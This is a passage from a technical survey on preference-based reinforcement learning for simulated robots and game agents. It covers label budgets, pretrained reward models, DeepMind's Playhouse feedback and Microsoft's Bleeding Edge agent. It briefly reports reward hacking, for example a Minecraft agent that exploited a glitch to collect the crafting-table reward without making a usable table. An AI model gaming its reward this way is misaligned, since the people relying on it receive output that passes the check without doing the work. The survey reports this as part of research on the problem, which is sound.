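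Robot arms needed far more labels. The budgets on Meta-World ran from 2,500 to 50,000 per task, and at 750 labels an hour the largest would take a person 67 hours. All of these labels were simulated. When the researchers did the labelling themselves, they taught simpler robots new behaviours with far fewer labels. The one-legged Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, and a four-legged robot learned to wave a leg from 200. Christiano and colleagues had needed 900 for their backflip, but neither backflip could be scored, so we don't know whether they were equally good.

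Exploration may not help much with robot arms. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, found that it made no large difference and left it out of their PEBBLE runs. Their explanation is that a running robot can try much of what its body can do fairly quickly, whereas an arm has to reach a specific object and handle it in a specific way. An arm can move through many new positions without ever touching the object.

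### A reward model trained on other tasks

Hejna and Sadigh pretrain the reward model and leave the policy untrained. Their idea is that someone who wants a robot to close a window has probably already trained robots on doors and drawers, and that the rewards for these tasks have a lot in common. They use an existing algorithm called MAML, which looks for starting weights that adapt quickly:

ψ ← ψ − β ∇ Σᵢ L(ψ − α ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

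ψ stands for the reward model's weights, Dᵢ for the comparisons from old task i, and L for the usual cross-entropy loss, while α and β are step sizes. The inner expression, ψ − α ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), gives the weights after one small step of learning on task i. The outer update then changes the starting point so that the loss after that step is as low as possible. The resulting model may be mediocre on every old task, but a few labels are enough to make it good at one of them, or at a similar new one.

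The old tasks were ten from Meta-World, each in 25 variations. A program used the written rewards to answer 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. On a new task, the system collects 8 to 20 labels at a time. After each session, it resets the reward model to its pretrained weights and refits it to all the labels so far. Results were worse without the reset.

With simulated labels, this method needed about a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budgets. It used 200 labels for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with these smaller budgets, but this method's agents ended up as good as those trained on the written reward on every task except pressing the button.

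The test with human labels was much smaller. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter article *Sample-Efficient Training for Robots* reports 100% success at opening a window after 64 human labels and 95% at closing a door after 100, compared with 10% and 75% for PEBBLE. The label counts match the paper, but the task in the paper was closing the window, not opening it. The paper gives success rates only as learning curves. Its text says PEBBLE was completely unable to close the window and made some progress on the door, which fits the newsletter's figures. The article also says people labelled all six new tasks, but in the paper a person labelled only these two and two simpler control problems.

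More importantly, a single person gave all the labels in this test and knew both the method and the benchmark. Each method also had only two training runs. On a simpler reaching task, four users gave 48 labels for each policy, and the pretrained reward model performed best for all of them. Its advantage shrank when users disagreed with the written reward more than a quarter of the time.

The door task also shows that pretraining can hinder learning. An arm can close a door by slamming into it, and PEBBLE could learn to do this, but the pretrained reward model favoured grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect that training a reward model from scratch would be better for a task very different from the old ones.

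### What replaces the missing labels

Each of these savings depends on an assumption. Demonstrations work if someone can do the task better than the early policy. The automatic labels rely on a stronger assumption, that any 1.7 seconds of the expert's play is better than any 1.7 seconds of the agent's. Exploration takes no human time, but it helps only if some of the novel behaviour it produces is useful. That seems reasonably likely for a body learning to walk, but unlikely for an arm that has to turn a key.

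A pretrained reward model has the most prerequisites. It needs related tasks with the same observations and actions, and usually a written reward for each of them. People would need 2,000 hours to supply the 1.5 million comparisons themselves, at 750 an hour. Where trained policies exist but rewards do not, Hejna and Sadigh suggest treating the window policy's behaviour as better at closing windows than the drawer policy's behaviour. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) makes the tradeoff more explicit. It spreads roughly the usual number of labels for a single task over many pretraining tasks, so that a new task needs only a few more. This is worthwhile for a robot maker with hundreds of tasks to teach, but not for someone with only one.

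Some recent methods aim to reduce human feedback by using other sources of information. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from a rough reward that encodes prior knowledge and uses comparisons only to learn what that reward lacks. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) use a pretrained vision-language model to compare most of the clips and ask people to label a sample of the pairs on which the model is uncertain. On Meta-World, this reduced the number of human labels needed by up to half.

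Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, object to relying on any earlier data. Their agent learns from scratch to predict the results of its actions. While labels are still coming in, it simulates many possible action sequences and picks those with a high predicted reward or uncertain predictions. Averaged over training, it succeeded 76% of the time on ten Meta-World tasks, against about 61% for two methods in the PEBBLE tradition. Directing exploration while people are giving feedback may therefore provide much of the benefit of a separate initial training phase.

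### How few labels are enough now?

The lowest recent label counts on the same Meta-World tasks come from two different set-ups. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) keeps PEBBLE's exploration phase but changes what follows. It selects pairs of clips in which the arm clearly moves, and in different directions, so that people can easily tell them apart. It also gives the agent a bonus for visiting states that are common in the labelled clips but that the agent has rarely reached. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) uses stored recordings of four policies, ranging from poor to good, instead of new practice. The table shows success rates with simulated labels, and the number of labels in brackets.

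| Method | Starts from | Closing a window | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, as run by Ni and colleagues | Exploration | 60% (250) | 60% (1,000) |
| Ni and colleagues | Exploration | 100% (250) | 100% (1,000) |
| Taranovic and colleagues | Stored recordings | 94% (50) | 70% (50) |
| Taranovic and colleagues | Stored recordings | 99% (500) | 98% (500) |

Fifty labels can now be nearly enough to train an agent to close a window, though Hejna and Sadigh's 2022 results with 64 human labels still look competitive. Harder tasks need more labels. With 50, Taranovic and colleagues' method opened a drawer only 40–44% of the time, less often than plain behavioural cloning (54%), and with 500 it reached only about 75%. Their figures are somewhat flattering because they come from the best point of each smoothed training curve.

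Label counts from different papers are hard to compare because the clips differ in length. Each clip lasted 10 steps in PEBBLE's original arm experiments, 25 in Hejna and Sadigh's, 50 in Ni and colleagues' and 64 in Taranovic and colleagues'. Longer clips probably explain part of the fall in label counts since 2021. Hejna and Sadigh found that PEBBLE also improved with 25-step clips and a different schedule for asking questions.

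The time per label also varies. Ibarz and colleagues' rate of 750 labels an hour is about five seconds per label. Hejna and Sadigh's user trained four policies side by side on the window task and answered their 256 questions in about 45 minutes, or 10 to 11 seconds each. That includes some training time, because the policies trained between small batches of questions. If a person has to wait for the robot, cutting the number of labels saves less time than the counts suggest.

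The number of comparisons also doesn't show how much the agent could already do. Taranovic and colleagues asked ten people for 50 comparisons each on two tasks and trained one policy per person. The policies opened a door 86% of the time and pressed a button 56% of the time. Behavioural cloning alone reached 74% and 45%, so learning from the comparisons added about 11 to 12 percentage points on each task.

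## How have game agents trained by imitation been improved with human judgements?

Taranovic and colleagues' simulated robot arms learned most of their skill through behavioural cloning, and people's comparisons improved them a little further. Two larger studies similarly used feedback to refine agents that had learned to act in 3D games from years of recorded human play. DeepMind (2022) collected millions of judgements from people to make its agent better at whatever they asked it to do. Researchers at Microsoft (2024) used a simulated labeller to teach their agent a single preference. Their experiment was narrower, but they measured each stage of training separately, which makes it easier to see what can go wrong between cloning and the final policy.

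### A household game with no score

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2021) describes an agent that acts in the Playhouse, a simulated house with randomly arranged rooms, furniture, toys and household objects. Two players control figures that can walk around, handle objects and exchange messages. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, carries them out or answers. The team recorded pairs of people playing five-minute episodes, 2.94 years of play in total, and trained the agent to copy the solvers. It succeeded 75% of the time with people who weren't trying to make it fail.

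Nobody could write a reward function for this game, because the recordings contain 778,808 different instructions and even a simple one can be ambiguous. A request to set a cup down near someone can be worded and carried out in many ways, and it is unclear how close counts as near. The team left reward-based training until after behavioural cloning because it expected people to be more willing to keep playing with an agent that was already somewhat competent.

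### Judging moments instead of episodes

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) then used the cloned agent as their base policy in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but they could not ask people to compare pairs of clips as Christiano and colleagues had. While two clips of the one-legged Hopper robot show the same body attempting the same thing, two Playhouse episodes usually differ in their rooms, objects, instructions and conversation. If the agent slowly lines up some fruit in one episode and quickly answers a question about a sofa in the other, it is hard to say which episode is better.

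One solution would be to start both episodes from the same state and have a person repeat the same instructions. But long interactions diverge even from identical starts, and with a real robot somebody would have to put everything back by hand.

Abramson and colleagues instead asked people to compare moments within a single episode. Raters watched a recording from the solver's viewpoint, moving back and forth through it to mark progress or regress. They gave a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or came closer to doing so, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck earned a positive mark and wandering into another room a negative one. Sensible questions, such as asking which ball the setter meant, also earned positive marks.

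The raters made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Each episode lasted five minutes, for a total of roughly three and a half years of play. Most episodes had only one rater. Some recordings showed two people playing together, which gave long examples of good behaviour. In others, a second person watched the agent, took over when it was clearly failing, finished the task and handed control back, so these recordings showed how to correct the agent's mistakes right after it made them.

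### How a mark becomes a reward

The reward model outputs a utility, U, which estimates how well the episode is going, given everything the solver has seen and read so far. A positive mark between two moments means the later one was better, and a negative mark means the earlier one was. The Bradley–Terry formula then works as it does for pairs of clips, but uses the two moments' utilities instead of the clips' total rewards.

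Suppose a rater makes three marks while the solver deals with the orange duck. The solver picks it up at 10 seconds (positive), drops it on the floor at 25 (negative) and puts it on the shelf at 40 (positive). The marks divide the episode into four stretches. Suppose we take one moment from each, A at 5 seconds, B at 20, C at 30 and D at 50, and the reward model currently gives them utilities of 0, 1, 0 and 2.

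| Moments | Marks between them | Better moment | Predicted probability of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Positive | B | 0.731 |
| B and C | Negative | B | 0.731 |
| C and D | Positive | D | 0.881 |
| A and C | Positive, negative | Ignored | – |
| B and D | Negative, positive | Ignored | – |
| A and D | Positive, negative, positive | Ignored | – |

Training ignores pairs of moments with both positive and negative marks between them, because the marks don't show whether the progress outweighed the mistake. This episode therefore provides no direct evidence that having the duck on the shelf (D) is better than not having started (A), and the network has to learn that from other episodes, such as those in which the solver makes no mistakes. A single mark still produces many comparisons, because every moment in the stretch before it can be paired with every moment in the stretch after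 it. Where there is no mark between two moments, the loss penalizes the squared difference of their utilities, which keeps U roughly flat while nothing important happens.

The reward for each step is the change in utility:

r_t = U(t+1) − U(t)

In the example, the agent earns +1 for picking up the duck, −1 for dropping it and +2 for putting it on the shelf. The total is 2, which is the final utility minus the initial utility. An agent can't collect unlimited reward by repeatedly picking up the duck and dropping it, as long as the utility goes back down each time.

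Discounting changes this sum slightly. The researchers used γ = 0.96, and for a long episode the discounted rewards add up to:

Σ γ^t r_t = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t U(t+1) − U(0)

The first term on the right averages the utility over time, with more weight on the near future. The agent therefore does best by reaching a high utility quickly and maintaining it. This may be one reason the trained agents also finished their tasks sooner than the cloned agent.

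The researchers also tried a more direct approach. They trained a network to predict whether a person would make a positive mark, a negative mark or none at each step, and used the predicted marks as rewards. This improved on the cloned agent but did significantly worse than the utility model, probably because people don't click at exactly the right instant. The utility model's comparisons only require the click to fall somewhere between two moments.

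Marks on recordings also leave gaps, because raters see only what the solver did. To fill some of these gaps, the researchers created artificial mistakes in about a third of the episodes. They either swapped in an instruction from another episode, so that the solver's behaviour no longer matched the request, or replaced what the solver wrote with an unrelated message.

### Training against a recording of a person

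Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than people could provide by playing live. Abramson and colleagues therefore used a method they call setter replay. They drew episodes from their recordings, restored the house to its starting state, and replayed the setter's behaviour step by step while the agent acted freely as the solver.

An agent can't learn to hold a real conversation by training with a recorded setter, because the recording can't react. If the agent asks whether to fetch the white ball or the red one, the recording continues unchanged. The researchers also trained some agents with a second network that had learned to imitate setters. In live play, these agents did as well as those trained on recordings, but they did worse on a set of difficult instructions, perhaps because the imitation setters gave easier instructions.

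The agent started from the cloned weights and kept learning from demonstrations throughout training. Half of each batch came from recordings of two people, used for the cloning loss, and the other half came from replayed episodes, used to train on the utility rewards.

The reinforcement learning loss had half the weight of the cloning loss for movement and a fiftieth for language. Training also penalised the agent for changing when it chose to write something. These settings probably limited how much the judgements could change the agent's answers, and the agent did improve less at answering questions than at carrying out instructions.

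### What the marks added

In live play, people gave the agent an average of 3.5 instructions per five-minute episode and judged whether it succeeded. It succeeded 89% of the time, about 93% of human solvers' rate, which puts the human rate at around 96%. The cloned agent did significantly worse. The 75% from 2021 came from a separate round of tests, so it is not a fair baseline.

Live tests are also biased. According to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), from the same team, people tend to give less capable agents somewhat easier instructions. This would understate the improvement over the cloned agent, and may also understate the agent's gap to human performance.

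A second test avoided this problem by giving every agent the same 162 instructions, taken from episodes in which people had deliberately tried to challenge the agent. The system replayed the start of each episode and then let the agent take over, ten times per instruction, and people judged the recordings. The agent trained on human judgements, which had 71 million weights, beat both the original cloned agent and a larger one with 165 million. A larger network was therefore not enough to match the gain from the judgements, though the comparison doesn't account for the effort of collecting them.

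On a task of placing one object next to another, the cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates, so more cloning would not have helped much. Adding reinforcement learning on the learned reward roughly doubled its success rate.

The researchers then tested written rewards by training an agent on six simple tasks for which a program could recognise success, such as lifting an object or naming its colour. The agent did well on those tasks but poorly on the 162 instructions from real people. Even a perfectly accurate reward for "lift the duck" can do very little to help an agent learn to arrange objects in a triangle. The result shows that six narrow rewards couldn't cover what people ask for in the Playhouse, not that written rewards always fail with people.

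Reinforcement learning from human judgements helped at every network size tested, from 5 million to 165 million weights, and larger networks did better. The learned reward also rose by a similar amount on episodes the agent had not trained on, so the agent wasn't just memorising the replayed instructions.

### A second round of marks

Abramson and colleagues also tested whether a second round of marks, on the improved agent's behaviour, would help. They focused on instructions to build towers. People asked the cloned agent to build various towers in 55,000 episodes, and raters marked the results. The researchers trained a reward model on these marks and used it to train a new agent. This agent then played another 66,000 episodes, which raters also marked. The researchers used the new marks to train a better reward model, and used that model to train a second agent.

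Each round improved the agent's score on a set of test instructions about towers, and after the second round, it scored higher than people did. At five minutes per episode, this took about 10,000 hours of interaction for a single skill. The result is good evidence that repeating the process can help, but not that a few rounds would make a general household agent better than people.

Judging individual moments also makes it harder to teach long plans. Raters may mark a necessary action as a step backwards, such as taking apart a leaning tower to rebuild it on a wider base, and an agent trained on such marks might never do it. Discounting future rewards adds to the problem. If the agent chose its actions 3.75 times a second, as in the 2021 design, a discount of 0.96 per step would halve the weight of a reward about every four and a half seconds. The final utility of a tower that takes a minute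 to build would then have almost no direct influence on the agent's first actions, so the marks for intermediate progress have to be accurate.

### Teaching an agent to choose one exit

The cloned agent in the Playhouse often failed at what people asked. The agent in the Microsoft study, *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024), also had to learn which of several reasonable things to do. The study used *Bleeding Edge*, an Xbox game for two teams of four. Each player starts on a small island and has to run to one of three jump pads, which launch players onto different parts of the main map. Human players use all three, but the researchers wanted an agent that always used the left-hand pad, or always the right-hand one.

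The game agent's training followed the stages used to train chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection, then trains on a smaller set of good answers, and finally learns from judgements of its own answers. In the equivalent first stage, the game agent learned to imitate players from 9,875 hours of individual play across 8,788 matches. Its policy is a transformer with 103 million weights that takes in about three seconds of the game's images and outputs controller actions ten times a second.

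All the results come from the June 2024 version of the paper. In the December 2025 revision, Jelley and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept for a broader argument that researchers should train agents the way they train language models.

In 1,000 test runs, the cloned agent reached a jump pad 56% of the time. An agent acting at random never does, so the cloned agent had learned a lot. It probably failed in the rest partly because the test differed from the recordings. The agent always played as Ninja, although it had learned from recordings of all thirteen characters, and it started each run with no memory of the preceding seconds, which the recordings usually included.

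The second stage was further cloning on 300 selected recordings, 100 for each pad, in which Ninja ran straight to the pad. This raised the success rate to 89%, with successes spread fairly evenly over the three pads. An agent trained only on those 300 recordings failed about 20% of the time, roughly twice as often as the agent trained in both stages. It also tended to keep running into the wall if it missed a pad, because none of the 300 recordings showed what to do next. The agent with the broader training sometimes turned round and tried again.

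At this point, the agent could reach a pad but had not been trained to prefer a particular one. Jelley and colleagues explain on their project page that imitation does not teach an agent to distinguish desired from undesired behaviour, so more recordings of ordinary play would not have fixed this.

### A reward model built from the agent

To teach the preference, the researchers recorded 2,400 runs by the fine-tuned agent and used 1,000 for training and 1,400 for testing. A simulated labeller ranked runs that reached the chosen pad first, runs that reached another pad second, and runs that reached no pad last. Within each group, it ranked shorter runs higher.

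The reward model reused the agent's transformer. The researchers kept the transformer's weights fixed, removed the part that chooses actions and trained a small network to turn its outputs over a whole run into a single score. The idea is that a network that has learned to steer towards jump pads must already represent something about where they are, so the reward model doesn't have to learn to recognise them from a few comparisons. Abramson and colleagues similarly started their reward model from the cloned agent's weights, and found that it helped to keep training it on cloning as well as on people's marks.

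Jelley and colleagues' reward model agreed with the simulated labeller on more than 90% of test pairs after training on about 100 comparisons, which they estimate a person could make in less than an hour. The comparisons overlapped heavily because the labeller compared every run in a set with every other run. Fifteen runs produce 105 pairs this way, and all 1,000 produce about 500,000.

As a control, the researchers trained a reward model on random projections of the images instead of the transformer's outputs. It did worse at every number of comparisons. For the right-hand pad, its accuracy fell to about 20%, far worse than guessing, as the number of comparisons grew. The researchers suspect that it had learned to favour short runs from one starting point. In the training data, 84% of the successful runs to the right-hand pad began there, so the starting point was a misleading clue to the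 labeller's preference.

This is good evidence for reusing the agent's network, but the control differed in other ways too. The transformer's outputs were twice as large and included information from the preceding three seconds, while each random projection covered a single image. Part of the advantage could come from that extra context rather than from what the network learned through cloning. A transformer of the same size with random weights would have been a fairer control.

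### Rewarding whole runs

In the last stage, the agent played 9,600 new episodes, which took about a day. After each one, the reward model gave the run a score R between 0 and 1. The researchers used REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient algorithms, with this loss:

loss = −R × Σ ln π(a_t | o_t)

Here π(a_t | o_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t. Reducing the loss makes every action in the run more likely, in proportion to the run's score. A run that scores 0.9 has nine times the weight of one that scores 0.1. The algorithm doesn't identify which actions mattered, so it also reinforces a pointless detour in an otherwise good run. Over many runs this averages out, because detours don't reliably lead to high scores.

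This simple method was enough because the reward came only at the end of a short run and the policy was already good. The researchers trained only the small output network after the transformer and left the rest unchanged. They found they didn't need the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

For the left-hand pad, all the reward models worked, even those trained on only 100 comparisons, though the more accurate ones generally produced better agents. Training took most of the 9,600 episodes, so the researchers added a step before reinforcement learning to speed it up. The reward model scored the agent's own runs from the reward model's training data, and the agent learned to imitate the highest-scoring 20%, which ranged from three runs in the smallest set of about fifteen to 200 in a set of 1,000. This step improved results with every reward model.

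### Why the right-hand pad was harder

The right-hand pad should have been just as easy to reach, but without the added copying step the agent reached it in only about 40% of runs after a day of training. With enough comparisons, the reward model was almost perfectly accurate for both pads, so the problem was in the behaviour it had to score.

Players start at one of four points, two on each side of the island. The fine-tuned agent's runs to the left-hand pad were spread fairly evenly across all four, but only 1% of its runs to the right-hand pad began on the right-hand side. Although the 300 selected recordings were balanced between the pads, training on them narrowed the agent's behaviour so much that it almost never went to the right-hand pad from the two right-hand starting points.

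REINFORCE can only strengthen actions that the agent tries. The fine-tuned agent reached each pad in roughly 30% of its runs, so about three runs in a thousand would have gone from a right-hand start to the right-hand pad. At that rate, a day of training would include around 30 such runs, compared with almost 3,000 from the left-hand starts. An agent that always succeeded from the left and never from the right would reach the pad in 50% of its runs, so a plateau near 40% is about what we'd expect.

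To test this explanation, the researchers skipped fine-tuning on the 300 recordings and applied reinforcement learning directly to the original cloned agent, whose routes were more varied. Its results for the two pads were much closer to each other, but it started with a lower success rate, learned more slowly and ended up worse than the fine-tuned agent. Fine-tuning on the selected recordings therefore made the agent more competent but less flexible.

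Copying the best-scored runs solved most of the problem. After that step and a day of reinforcement learning, with the reward model trained on 500,000 comparisons, the agent reached the chosen pad almost every time, left or right. According to the researchers, this works because copying makes the preferred behaviour more common before reinforcement learning begins. It's slightly surprising that this was enough, since nearly all the copied runs to the right-hand pad must have begun on the left. Perhaps the agent learned a general tendency to head for that pad, and so succeeded often enough when starting from the right for REINFORCE to improve on.

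Reinforcement learning can also narrow behaviour by itself. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement* (2025) describes how it tends to concentrate a pretrained policy on a few high-reward behaviours that the policy already had. A common way to detect this is to measure how often at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a base policy solves each of ten tasks 20% of the time, while a fine-tuned one always solves six and never solves the other four. With one attempt at each task, the fine-tuned policy solves 60% of them and the base policy 20%. With 20 attempts at each, the base policy solves nearly 99% and the fine-tuned one still solves 60%. The single-attempt success rate would not reveal the loss, which matters only if someone later wants to train the agent on one of those four tasks.

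However, a narrower starting policy is sometimes an advantage. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a Minecraft agent that was cloned from online videos and then trained further on written rewards. The agent found a glitch that earned it the reward for making a crafting table without producing a usable one. This didn't happen when researchers started from a version trained only on the first few minutes of human games, in which players consistently make crafting tables and simple tools. That version's habits apparently kept it away from the glitch. Variety in the starting policy is therefore useful only among acceptable ways of doing the task.

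### How the two studies compare

The table sets out the main differences.

| | Abramson and colleagues | Jelley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of judgements | People | Simulated labeller |
| What they judged | Moments within an episode | Whole runs of about ten seconds |
| Number of judgements | 5.1 million marks | 100 to 500,000 comparisons |
| When the reward arrives | At every step | At the end of a run |
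| Limit on changes to the policy | Continued cloning | Most weights fixed |
| Main result | 89% success in live play | Almost 100% at the chosen pad |

The label counts differ mostly because the tasks differ. A run to a jump pad has one goal and lasts a few seconds, so two runs are easy to compare and one score at the end is enough. A five-minute Playhouse episode has several instructions, so it would be hard to tell from a single score which part went well. Abramson and colleagues didn't measure how performance depended on the number of marks, so far fewer than five million might have been enough.

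DeepMind's results are stronger evidence that human judgements can improve an agent, because real people both gave the marks and judged the outcome. In the Microsoft study by Jelley and colleagues, the labels came from a simple rule, applied consistently and without error. Training an agent to play "more aggressively" to a game designer's taste would be a harder test. The Microsoft study is more useful for diagnosing failures, because the researchers recorded what the agent could do after every stage. Without those records, they might have blamed the reward model for the agent's trouble with the right-hand pad.

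### Later work in Minecraft and other simulated worlds

Recent work addresses several of the practical problems in these two studies, though often without basing the reward on human judgements. One problem is that practising in the game is difficult, because modern games often have to run in real time and the Playhouse agent could practise only with recorded setters. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) avoids this practice. Its Minecraft agent, Dreamer 4, learns a model that predicts how the game will look after each action. The agent then trains by cloning and learns to predict rewards, and its final reinforcement learning takes place entirely inside the learned model. The main test is obtaining diamonds, which a program can detect, so the paper does not show how well the approach would work with a reward that depends on human judgement.

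When an agent works alongside a person, the person is the hardest part to simulate. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains assistants for a building game based on Minecraft. One of them follows the first two stages of the Microsoft study, with general pretraining and then cloning from recordings of expert human assistants. To choose its training settings, the researchers trained 540 versions and tested each in 100 episodes with a model that imitates human players. Running those 54,000 episodes with people would hardly have been practical. But DeepMind's results with imitation setters showed that an agent can do well with simulated partners and still be weaker on the more difficult requests from real people.

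*Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to learning from human preferences. It starts with well-trained game agents and fits a reward model to a limited set of existing human data. Because the data may show behaviour quite unlike the agent's own, the method introduces the preferences gradually, in a planned order.

People have also judged parts of an episode, as in DeepMind's work, in simulated societies where language models control the characters. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026), people accept or reject what a character does at a single step, given its situation. The model trains first on the accepted outputs, then on pairs of accepted and rejected ones. Both outputs in a pair respond to the same situation, so people can compare them directly, which they could not do with two whole Playhouse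 episodes. This is easy to arrange when a step is text, but in a physical task someone would have to return the world to exactly the same state before the agent could try again.

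## How can a skilled agent's style be changed without losing its skill?

Teaching the *Bleeding Edge* agent to prefer one jump pad didn't conflict with anything it had learned. Conflicts are more likely for agents trained on a written reward, which often reach high scores in ways people dislike. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes simulated robot hands that throw an object and then twist their fingers around each other. The written reward covers the throw but not the fingers. People can easily spot the odd movement in a video, and a reward model can learn from their comparisons. But further training on the new reward may ruin the throw.

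### Why a new reward can destroy an old skill

Researchers call this loss of skill "unlearning." One cause is the value function, which training uses to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. After initial training, it predicts returns under the original reward. If the reward suddenly changes, those predictions are wrong, and so are the updates that depend on them.

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, traced the mechanism in a related setting, where the reward stays the same but the value estimates are too low. Their agents first learn from recordings, with a method that deliberately underestimates the value of unfamiliar actions, and then practise in the environment. If the agent's usual action leads to a return of 8 but the estimate is 3, and the agent tries a worse action that returns 5, training will favour the worse action because 5 is more than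 3. In one of their experiments, the agent's success rate dropped when practice began and recovered as the estimates rose to the right scale.

When the reward changes, the existing value function can predict returns that are too high or too low. If it predicts a return of 8 and the new reward gives a return of at most 2, every action appears worse than expected, and training discourages the agent's best actions along with its worst. The policy can then deteriorate further, because once it has drifted, it gathers less experience of skilled behaviour to learn from.

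Fine-tuning can destroy an agent's skill very quickly. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, trained a simulated robot arm and hand to pick up objects and move them into a target position, then switched the reward to inserting a peg into a hole. The base policy could already lift and move the peg reliably, but with ordinary fine-tuning its success rate fell to zero within a few updates. The experiment used no human feedback, but a skilled agent trained on a new reward model faces the same problem.

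### Adding the learned reward to the written one

The simplest remedy is to keep rewarding the old skill:

r = r_written + λ × r_learned

The weight λ sets how much task performance the agent should give up for better style. Suppose policy A earns 10 on the task and 0 from the reward model, and policy B earns 9 and 2. Their totals are 10 and 9 + 2λ, so B scores higher once λ exceeds 0.5. Below that, training favours A, no matter how many labels people provide. But there may be a policy C that earns only 2 on the task and 5 from the reward model. C scores higher than B once λ exceeds about 2.3, so the useful weights lie between 0.5 and 2.3.

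These limits depend on the reward model's scale, which is largely arbitrary. If all its outputs doubled, the useful range would be 0.25 to about 1.2. Ding and colleagues therefore multiplied the learned reward by a small constant and by the average size of the written reward, which they tracked during training. In their tests, this usually gave higher success rates than leaving the reward unscaled.

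The experiments used two simulated hands on 17 tasks, such as catching objects and opening a bottle. In each of four rounds, five people made 1,000 comparisons between videos, choosing the attempt that looked more human-like. The reward model received only a hand's joint positions and motor commands from a third of a second of motion. It couldn't detect whether the hand had caught the object, so the written reward was essential.

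After the fourth round, the labellers preferred the fine-tuned policies in 35.7% of evaluations and the original ones in 13.4%, and were unsure in the rest. After one round, the figures had been closer, at 25.1% and 22.2%. The same five people provided the training labels and judged the results, so this doesn't show that other people would agree.

The average success rate fell from 55% to 47%. Part of this drop is doubtful, because the paper reports an original success rate of 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.94 for one task, which is impossible for a quantity between 0 and 1. Without that task, the average fell from about 53% to 48%. On four other tasks not used to train the reward model, the labellers preferred the fine-tuned policies by 24.9% to 13.0%, and success rates hardly changed.

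### Retraining the value function first

A mixed reward still differs from the old one, so the value function's estimates start out wrong. A common solution is a warm-up, in which the policy stays fixed until the value function has trained on the new reward.

Lee and colleagues measured how much this helps. The peg task also gave the agent different observations, so they first trained a new network to copy the base policy's actions from those observations. Then they warmed up the value function and fine-tuned the policy with a low learning rate, which makes each update small. They also trained versions without some of these measures, running each version five times. Each success rate in the table is the share of simulated robots in a successful state at a given moment.

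| Version | Runs that reached full difficulty | Success |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures | 5 of 5 | 46.0% |
| No copying | 4 of 5 | 38.5% |
| No warm-up | 4 of 5 | 28.4% |
| Neither copying nor warm-up | 0 of 5 | 26.6% |
| Copying and warm-up, with a learning rate 100 times higher | 0 of 5 | 0% |

The warm-up added 17.6 percentage points, but it didn't prevent unlearning when the policy changed too fast. A wrong value function therefore only partly explains unlearning, at least on this task. The researchers also tightened PPO's limit on how far each update can move action probabilities, but this made little difference once the learning rate was low.

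In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026), a new value function converged quickly during a warm-up that took only 0.5% of the training steps. Letting the value function influence the policy during the warm-up generally worked better than not doing so, especially on harder tasks. This seems to contradict the usual advice to freeze the policy, but the policy was also being trained with behavioural cloning, which probably limited the harm from early errors in the value function.

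### Penalising distance from the base policy

Another remedy is to make the agent pay for behaving differently from the base policy. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a situation s, it is:

KL = Σ π(a|s) ln [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the base policy, and the sum runs over all actions a. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and grows as the new policy relies more on actions that the base policy rarely took. Training then maximises the learned reward minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

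The robot arm in the drawer example slams the drawer 80% of the time and pushes it gently 20% of the time. Reversing these proportions gives a KL divergence of 0.83, and never slamming gives 1.61. Suppose the reward model gives a gentle push a reward of 1 and a slam a reward of 0. For a single decision like this, the best policy's probabilities are the base policy's probabilities multiplied by exp(reward / β), then rescaled to add up to 1. With a strong penalty, β = 5, the arm pushes gently only 23% of the time. This rises to 40% with β = 1 and 97% with β = 0.2.

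If the base policy gives an action zero probability, multiplying that probability leaves it at zero, whatever the reward. This keeps the agent away from strange behaviour that happens to score well under the reward model, but it also makes the penalty unsuitable for teaching entirely new movements.

The penalty can also replace a written reward. In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) split it into two parts, β ln π₀ and −β ln π. The first rewards actions that were likely under the base policy, and the second rewards variety. If the base policy was optimal for the old reward plus an equally strong bonus for variety, its probabilities contain information about the old reward, because better actions are more likely. Under this assumption, training with the penalty produces the policy that would be best for the sum of the old and new rewards.

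This is useful when a policy comes from behavioural cloning and nobody has written down a reward. *MEReQ* (2024) and *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) apply a related method, residual Q-learning, to rewards learned from people's interventions. Because real policies are rarely optimal and the strength of their original variety bonus may be unknown, Wang and colleagues suggest setting the weights of the two parts separately.

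In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty on cloned diffusion policies for simulated robots. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of actions. A person labelled 1,024 pairs of single moments for each preference, and the resulting reward model replaced the task reward entirely.

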